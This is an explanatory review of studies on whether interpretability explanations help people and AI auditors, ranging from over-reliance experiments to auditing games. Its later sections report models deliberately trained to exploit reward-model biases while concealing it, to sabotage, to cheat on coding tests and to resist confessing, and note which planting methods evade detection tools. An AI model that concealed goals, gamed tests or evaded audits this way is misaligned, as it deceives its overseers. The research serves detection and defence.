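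Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When participants had to estimate each price before they saw the model, those who could see its workings became better at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference between the groups. Someone using an interpretability tool may therefore be able to predict a model's behaviour but still fail to notice when it is wrong.

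Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested other ways to make people think before accepting advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw the advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

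| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI helped on average, but its mistakes misled nearly everyone who would otherwise have chosen correctly. Making people think first reduced this harm. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people also rejected some good advice. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67%. A release committee that mainly fears false reassurance might accept that loss in exchange for being misled less often when the AI is wrong.

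People who trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong, and people tended to prefer the designs that did the least to prevent over-reliance. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it's unclear how much of the over-reliance came from the explanations and how much from the advice itself.

### Experts make the same mistakes

Experts might use explanations better than online recruits, who have little at stake when judging meals or beer reviews. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from real case descriptions. Half saw only an AI's assessment, and the other half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray it had relied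 on.

Without the AI, the clinicians were about 73% accurate. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The researchers deliberately biased some of the other models, including one that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and, as Physician's Weekly reports, by 9.1 with them. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant.

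The heatmaps showed evidence of the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, but the clinicians generally failed to use it. Half of the AI assessments they saw were biased, presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment measures how much damage bad advice does rather than how often it occurs.

Two recent publications report more mixed results. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

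Step-by-step explanations improved radiologists' diagnoses in a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

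Some of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning still helped after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. But it had no significant effect in the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format. This analysis leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

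A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. This format, which reflects how doctors are taught to consider alternatives, encouraged over-reliance. When the first diagnosis on the list and its justification were both wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats. In general, the correctness of an explanation had little effect on whether radiologists took the advice.

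Some favourable results come from experiments that could not have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the researchers showed people only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, even a random heatmap. To find out whether an explanation improves judgement, researchers have to include wrong advice and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

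### What changes when people learn the answers

In most of these experiments, people never found out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this makes explanations look worse than they are. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the papers included groups that saw the correct answer after each question.

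People who had explanations but no feedback scored 0.31 below the better of the human and the AI alone, while people who had both scored 0.30 above it. The difference is large, but the second figure is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its range of uncertainty is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

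Bansal and colleagues gave their participants feedback after every question, and those who saw explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. But those who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well. So a positive score on Berger and colleagues' measure shows that people and AI worked well together, but it doesn't establish that the explanations helped.

The idea is still plausible, because someone who keeps seeing which explanations accompany wrong answers may learn the warning signs. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had question-by-question data, people learned to side with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals.

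### Judging a whole model

The experiments above asked people to judge one case at a time, but a release committee has to judge a whole model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a decision closer to the committee's in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment.

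A control group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most
- scores for how much the model relied on particular concepts, which someone has to specify in advance
- the training images that most influenced a prediction

The researchers told some participants to watch for irrelevant cues. None of the explanations was effective at exposing the flawed models to participants who received no warning. For those who were warned, only the concept scores worked, and only for cues that were visible in the image. In separate tests without human participants, heatmaps sometimes made a sound model look as though it relied on an irrelevant cue.

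The explanations therefore worked only when the developer already suspected the flaw. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a text tag can check without an explanation, by adding the tag to some images and seeing whether the answers change. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their own models were flawed this way. Developers need the most help with flaws nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders may do better with such flaws because they don't require anyone to name the problem first, but this experiment tested neither.

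### How far this applies to safety teams

Safety staff have far more time than most of these participants. Those in Bansal and colleagues' study spent about 17 seconds on each review, while an auditor can spend days on a model and check a surprising result in several ways. Expertise should help too, although the clinicians' results show that bad advice can still mislead experts.

Some interpretability tools also play a different role from the AI in the experiments, which usually recommended an answer that people could simply accept. A probe's flag is much like such a recommendation, so over-reliance is a clear risk for transcript reviewers. A translated activation, such as the one from the blackmail test, doesn't come with a recommendation, so someone still has to work out what it implies about releasing the model. But a fluent, specific sentence may seem more reliable than it is, just as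 random highlighting made the hotel-review model more persuasive.

Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis also leaves out the tasks where interpretability has the most to offer, because it includes only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone. Nobody can read a model's raw activations without a tool, so a tool that makes this possible could be valuable even if explanations add little to tasks people can already do.

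The type of task may also matter. When people chose from a fixed set of options, they and the AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. When they created something, such as text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it. That gain is not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task is. Inventing new attacks on a model is arguably closer to creative work, while deciding whether to release it is a choice between a few options. If the pattern carries over, interpretability outputs would be more useful for suggesting new attacks to red-teamers than for deciding whether to release the model.

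Safety teams could use some of the protections that worked in these experiments. For example, a release committee could write down its risk estimate before seeing the interpretability results, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate prices before seeing the model.

Feedback is harder to arrange for release decisions than for transcript reviews, where staff often learn within hours whether a flagged problem was real. A release committee could practise on models in which another team has planted flaws. Researchers already use such models to test human auditors.

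## How much of an explanation's information do its readers use?

An explanation can fail to improve decisions because it contains nothing its readers don't already know, or because they overlook useful information in it. A developer needs a better tool in the first case and training for staff in the second. Most user studies can't distinguish these cases because they measure only how well people did, not how well they could have done. Guo and colleagues do so by comparing people with an ideal reader who makes the best possible use of the same information.

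### Three values of an explanation

The comparison requires a precisely defined decision. Researchers have to list the possible states of the world (a transcript is bad or harmless), the available actions (flag it or leave it), and the signals the reader sees before acting. They also need a utility u(a, s), which scores action a in state s, and data on how often each signal occurs with each state.

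The ideal reader knows these frequencies, updates correctly on the signal V, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. With and without the signal, this reader's average scores are:

R(V) = E[max E[u(a, s) given V]]

R(none) = max E[u(a, s)]

The difference between them is the value of information, applied here to a single case instead of a study. R(V) is an upper limit for people too, because nobody who sees only V can do better on average.

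Suppose half the transcripts in a set are bad, and a reader's score is the share they classify correctly. An ideal reader of the transcripts would score 90%. Human reviewers score 70% on their own, for bad and harmless transcripts alike, and 75% with an explanation. The table uses these invented numbers. In it, X is the transcript, H is the decisions people make without the explanation, and B is people's actual average score.

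| Value | Formula | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(none) | The most anyone could gain from reading the case | 90 − 50 = 40 points |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(H) | The part of that gain missing from people's own decisions | 90 − 70 = 20 points |
| Behavioural | B with the explanation − B without it | The measured effect of showing the explanation | 75 − 70 = 5 points |

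The reviewers' improvement is a quarter of what was left to gain.

R(H) is the score of an ideal reader who sees only the reviewers' decisions. It can be higher than the reviewers' own score. If the reviewers were wrong 70% of the time, R(H) would be 70%, because the ideal reader would learn to reverse every answer. R(H) therefore measures how much information the decisions contain, even if the reviewers use it badly. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies the same idea to look for information that people use and the AI doesn't, and information that the AI uses and people don't.

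The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. If it is small, no explanation can help much, and researchers should choose another task. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate what an explanation Z conveys by itself, R(Z) − R(none), and what it adds to people's own decisions, R(H, Z) − R(H). In a demonstration with chest X-rays, the theoretic value was about 0.12, a quarter of the score available with no signal. None of the four kinds of explanation they tried added much to the decisions, which they simulated from radiologists' reports.

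### Why an ideal reader would gain nothing

A heatmap colours the words of a hotel review by a fixed rule. An ideal reader already knows how likely a review is to be fake, given its words and the model's answer, so if they have both, the colours can't change their estimate.

Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation Z that a fixed rule computes from the input X and the prediction Y:

R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

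The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. A signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from that other signal, perhaps by adding noise, without learning anything more about the state. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original to someone who updates correctly, whatever decision they face.

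It remains to show that the signals with and without the explanation are garblings of each other. To add the explanation, one only has to apply the rule:

Pr(x, y, z given s) = Pr(z given x, y) × Pr(x, y given s)

Pr(z given x, y) is 1 for the explanation that the rule produces and 0 for any other. It doesn't depend on the state s, so adding the explanation to x and y gives no new information about s. Deleting the explanation leaves x and y unchanged, so the signals have the same value with or without it.

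Anyone who shows people an explanation of information they already have is assuming that they can't make full use of it on their own, which is a safe assumption. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Someone who intercepts it has all the information it contains but can't use any of it without doing the computation to decrypt it. An explanation can help by doing some of the reader's computation.

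Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of limited reader. Some perceive the case imprecisely, and an explanation can direct their attention to what matters. Others form the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation can help them check the prediction. But readers who know nothing about how the evidence relates to the truth cannot judge either the prediction or the explanation. They would benefit only if the explanation included direct information about the answer, such as how likely the prediction is to be right.

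### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two of the experiments from the previous section. In the hotel-review experiment, they estimated how much each explanation changed accuracy compared with showing the model's answer alone.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of important words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
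| Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The decisions of people who saw only the model's answer contained about a fifth of the theoretic value. By these rounded figures, the theoretic value was about 0.5, and the heatmap's gain was about a quarter of the remaining four-fifths.

Random highlighting produced most of the gain, presumably because it made people follow a model that was usually right, so the gain doesn't mean people used a quarter of the missing information. The 0.03 difference between the two heatmaps is a better measure of how much the choice of highlighted words contributed, though the intervals overlap.

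Lai and Tan also ran a test in which participants saw explanations without the model's answer, so they couldn't simply follow it. The heatmap improved accuracy only slightly, and the similar reviews had no significant effect. Even the slight gain may have depended on three practice reviews participants saw beforehand. One participant had noticed that the deceptive practice review used "my" and "I" most often, and looked for the same pattern. Without such knowledge, a reader can't tell whether a highlighted "my" suggests that a review is deceptive or genuine.

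An explanation can also be useful without giving any information about the particular case. The statement that the model was 87% accurate was the same for every review, so it couldn't help anyone tell one review from another. Yet it raised people's accuracy more than the heatmap did. Guo and colleagues note that a summary like this can be more useful than a detailed explanation if it helps people make better use of the information they already have.

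The other reanalysis covered the book and beer reviews. Across four kinds of explanation, the effects ranged from 0.00 to 0.01 for books and from −0.02 to 0.00 for beer. Some of the explanations were informative by themselves, but people can already tell whether a review is positive. Almost none of the explanations added anything to people's decisions, so R(H, Z) was about the same as R(H).

Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this result. The claim is plausible, but they made it after the results were known. They recommend first collecting people's decisions without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds the most to those decisions. A safety team could do this cheaply before paying for a full trial.

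Every review is different, so an ideal reader fitted to the raw text could memorise the answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts and calculating the ideal reader's score from the groups. However, because the participants saw the full reviews, the researchers acknowledge that this score may not be an upper limit on what people could achieve.

### What a transcript leaves out

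Blackwell's argument doesn't carry over directly to activations, because they depend on the model's weights as well as its input, and an auditor who has only the transcript can't calculate them. A model with a hidden goal has different weights from one without it, so the same input and output can come with different activations. The explanation is then no longer a garbling of the transcript, and a probe could distinguish two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal.

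*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that a skilled enough monitor that knew the model's weights would learn nothing from the activations, because it could run the model itself. For a monitor that doesn't know the weights, the activations can contain information that the transcript lacks.

Developers have the weights, so in theory the output of their interpretability tools gives them no new information. It is still useful, like the decrypted message, because they couldn't work it out unaided. An outside auditor with only transcripts lacks the information in the weights altogether.

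Access to activations should matter most for questions that inputs and outputs can't settle. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found this pattern in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, where they trained small neural networks to act as auditors. When the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to internals. Access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had secretly replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different input. Access to one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by language models, and access to further layers mattered much less.

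A test that asks only about the input can't show that a tool reveals anything about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods of turning activations into text, using questions such as which currency a country uses. On average, the better method answered 64% correctly for one model and 61% for another. The same models scored 64% and 68% when given only the original text. In a further test, the model doing the translating had information that the model under study lacked, and its answers often came from that information rather than from the model under study. An auditor could mistake such an answer for a finding about the model under study.

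An interpretability tool also has to improve on the model's own explanation of its behavior. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as breaking a safety policy when logging is off. They also trained some of the models to explain their rule honestly and others to give a false one, and gave the rest no training in explanation. A language model then predicted each model's decisions from ten examples, with or without an interpretability output.

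When the models' own explanations were honest, they worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When explanations were missing or false, tools that measured how strongly each part of the input affected the decision added three to five percentage points. SAEs gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected what was in the input rather than which parts the model's decision depended on.

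Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can raise an ideal reader's accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool adds about the model's answer beyond the examples, the model's explanation and the new input. A tool that adds no information therefore gives no gain. But the limit is loose, since less than a hundredth of a bit allows a gain of five percentage points.

Information can also get lost when a tool translates activations into words. Denamganaï gave a model multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it matched the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts looked alike in both cases, but a linear probe on the activations could help tell them apart. The explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) never mentioned the hint. On a scale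 where 0% is no better than reading an explanation of some other case and 100% is a perfect score, no reader of these explanations gained more than 8%. Training the reader better would hardly help, because the explanations contain so little of the information in the activations.

These models were small, and each explanation described a single activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let NLAs draw on several layers and positions. Their changes improved performance on auditing tests, such as identifying whether a hint had misled a model, but prolonged training could make some auditing results worse.

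Denamganaï gives a reason not to judge NLAs by how well they reconstruct activations. If the model writing the explanations always swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive", and its partner swapped them back before reconstructing the activation, the reconstruction would be just as accurate, but a human reader would draw the opposite conclusion. Denamganaï also cites an experiment with a less extreme result, in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA's training from implausible explanations. The resulting explanations accounted for almost as much of the variation in the activations as a standard NLA's (68% versus 70%), but far fewer of their claims were plausible (0.7% versus 7.6%).

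### An audit for toxic training data

Guo and colleagues also applied their method to a simple safety audit. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones, and randomly chose one of them to continue each test text. Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human reader, then judged whether the chosen model's training data had been toxic, using the text, the continuation and up to five SAE features with written labels. Qwen3-14B had also written those labels.

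| SAE features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The ideal reader got about 96% of the theoretical value from the first three features, and its benefit levelled off there. Qwen gained little from those three but continued to improve with a fourth and fifth, which gave the ideal reader almost no new information. Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen failed to extract information that was available, and they suggest remedies such as training the reader.

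The audit also shows that the theory needs adjusting, because the upper limit can depend on the interpretability method as well as the task. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, uses the audit as an example while arguing that the limit belongs only to the task, which is correct for a heatmap of a review. In the audit, however, the researchers chose the model at random, so the input text can't reveal which model continued it, and all the useful information has to come from the continuation or the features. Guo and colleagues' estimate of the limit takes both into account, but a tool that read the activations better could raise it.

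The measured gains are less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. Qwen may overlook different things than a human auditor would. Only the prompt that included features told Qwen it was a "model security analyst", so that role may explain some of the gain. The increase from one feature to five is better evidence, because those prompts used the same template. Neither version told Qwen how common toxic training was or how the researchers would score its answers. Hullman argues that people need to know both before anyone can judge their performance.

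The score was accuracy, which weights false positives and false negatives equally, and few safety teams would do that. Guo and colleagues' method of comparing evidence across many possible payoffs would help, since it amounts to repeating the calculation at every possible action threshold. The result resembles a decision curve, but it compares what an ideal reader could achieve rather than what people did.

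Qwen also judged each text separately, whereas an auditor would look at many outputs from the same model. Suppose a reader judges 50% of texts correctly without the features and 54% with them. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 texts read with the features would identify the model correctly 79% of the time. The improvement would be smaller in practice because a reader who misunderstands a feature is likely to make the same mistake repeatedly.

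## Do interpretability tools help auditors find and explain problems?

Researchers can use an auditing game to test whether a tool helps people judge a whole model. One team trains a hidden problem into a model, and auditors try to identify it. Some auditors have the tool and others don't, and the difference in their success rates is the tool's uplift. The game is closer to a real decision than an accuracy test is, because auditors have to choose what to investigate and interpret the results.

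### From human teams to automated auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with human teams. The game used a planted-behaviour model, which is a model deliberately trained to have a hidden problem. This one was a version of Claude that secretly tried to give answers that reward models, the automated graders used in training, would score highly. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal what it was doing.

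Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Access clearly mattered, but the result doesn't establish which kind. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the successful teams' methods, but those teams could also look for clues in the training data.

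People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

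If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Pooling many runs therefore did only as well as four independent runs would have if someone could always pick out the right answer. Either the runs tended to make the same mistakes, or the right answer was hard to recognise among the wrong ones.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning, but the two may have served the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may have only helped the agents find those documents, which a developer could do by searching the training data directly.

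Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, which may have inflated the success rate. And agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor to the same degree.

None of these games included a harmless model, so they could not measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither harmless model. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour. The result also applies to Anthropic's auditing methods as a whole, so it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

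### Comparing 13 sets of tools

A tool that works on one model with a planted behaviour may fail on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 such models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

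Each behaviour comes in four versions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method also penalised examples of confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every target model 16 times in each configuration.

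| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with inputs written by a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with inputs written by a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with inputs written by a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

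The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion makes the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, these tools did no better than chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%). They helped only when a second model generated many varied inputs and returned all the results.

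The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into next-word predictions. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
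| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering, which pushes the model's activations towards honest answers, lowers these averages. Even on the easiest models, it reduced success to 11 points below chat alone. By these figures, the other four white-box tools averaged about 51% on the easiest models, a gain of 11 points, and made almost no difference across the three harder groups combined. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the most useful. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group.

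The gain on the easiest models may be somewhat inflated, because Sheshadri and colleagues used six of those 14 models to develop their tools. The comparison with the best black-box tools, however, slightly favoured the black-box tools. The SAEs, activation oracles and logit lens read activations only from 50 generic prompts, while the second AI model could write new prompts for the black-box tools and use the agent's suggestions about what to try. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of particular laws may leave little trace in the activations from a generic prompt.

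Text completion had a success rate of 87% or 83% on the models that learned from documents, depending on their training against confessing. Its overall rate was 58%, so its rate on the models that learned from conversations was only about 31%. Asking a model to continue a document is a good way to find a behaviour it learned from documents, but a real flaw may have no documents describing it. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

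Results varied more between behaviours than the averages suggest. On an easy model trained to be sceptical of laws regulating AI, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. The SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about policy until the bias emerged. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find a model's habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, while with user sampling it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another. The model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this clue.

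The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. That suits red-teamers, who can check ten leads with little effort, but a release committee would not know which guess was right, or whether the model had a problem at all.

### Why correct evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour, because running full investigations for every change to a tool would have been impractical. Some tools passed this check but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

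Agents sometimes don't use a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a second model, the agent never tried it. Agents working alone succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the tool reliably revealed when a second model wrote the inputs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often choosing opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

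A tool can also distract the agent from a method that was working. Agents that read summaries of Petri's transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Petri helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, agents found that a model deferred to users who were wrong, up from 17 without Petri. But they found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up on these false confessions.

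Even an agent that pays attention to the right evidence may draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the answers the tests expected. The SAE returned features for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which were directly relevant. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

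Several of these examples involve black-box tools, so the gap is not specific to interpretability. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap when a language model overlooked information in SAE features that an ideal reader would have used. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. That would help most with the third cause, but an agent that trusts a misleading tool will still waste time. Developers can address the first cause without waiting for better agents by having software automatically run the tool on a varied set of inputs.

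### Finding a hidden motive without the training data

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have produced the best result for a white-box tool in an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploits the biases of reward models, and tested whether a tool could reveal the model's motive to an auditor who had no access to the incriminating documents. They trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic text, then gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools. Listing the model's odd habits was not enough to win; the agent had to establish that the model knew these habits were documented biases of reward models.

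Without the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and applied the NLA to the response. The NLA's output described the choice of chocolate as a case of known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Adding the SAE didn't reliably help, whichever other tools the agent had.

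The benefit depended on what else the agent could use.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Pretraining data only, which included the invented documents | No benefit |
| All training data | More wins |

Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for a phrase such as "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The NLA was nearly a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped these agents make up for a poor search strategy. A developer with good search tools and a sensible plan might therefore gain little from an NLA on a problem like this one. The NLA would help more if the problem had no obvious source in the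 data, which Anthropic considers possible for real misalignment.

The researchers had information that an ordinary auditor would lack. Earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint, so they trained the NLA on activations from that layer. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who didn't know where to look might have picked the wrong layer. The researchers also changed the grading rules from Anthropic's earlier experiment to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results hard to compare with the earlier 13%.

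NLAs helped agents explain a model's odd habits that they had already noticed, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. An explanation may add little to a release decision, because a developer that knows its model discourages people from seeing a doctor already has a reason to delay. It is more useful to the team that has to retrain the model, since one underlying motive may be easier to remove than 47 separate habits.

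### Some planted behaviours are easier to read than others

AuditBench's results varied with the training method, even though the 14 behaviours stayed the same. If researchers happen to plant a behaviour in a way that leaves obvious traces, a tool may look much better than it would on a real flaw. Minder and colleagues had already raised this concern with an experiment. They compared a model's activations before and after training on one subject, and found that amplifying the average difference often revealed that subject.

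In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on some models just because their quirk was stronger. AuditBench did not have this control.

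Six of the methods add the quirk after the model's ordinary training, as researchers usually do. The seventh mixes it into the stage of that training in which the model learns to prefer some responses to others. This is closer to how a real flaw might arise, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering.

The researchers created 96 more models by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's responses. In the main test of activation oracles, an AI investigator tried to identify a quirk by questioning an oracle about activations from prompts unrelated to that quirk.

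| How the model acquired its quirk | Share of attempts that identified it |
|---|---|
| All the directly trained models, on average | 41.1% |
| Quirk mixed into ordinary preference training | 10.8% |
| All the distilled models, on average | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a model given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |

The low scores of distilled models may be due to their training data, which contains only another model's responses, written in that model's ordinary style, and none of the strange documents or conversations that planted the quirk.

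Szablewski and colleagues found that diluting the planted data with unrelated text didn't consistently make a behaviour harder to find, although researchers have often assumed that it does, as Minder and colleagues reported. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, dilution made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about as hard in four. Changing the base model or the source of the training data also changed the results. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the large gaps between methods, although the researchers checked this only for the cake-baking quirk.

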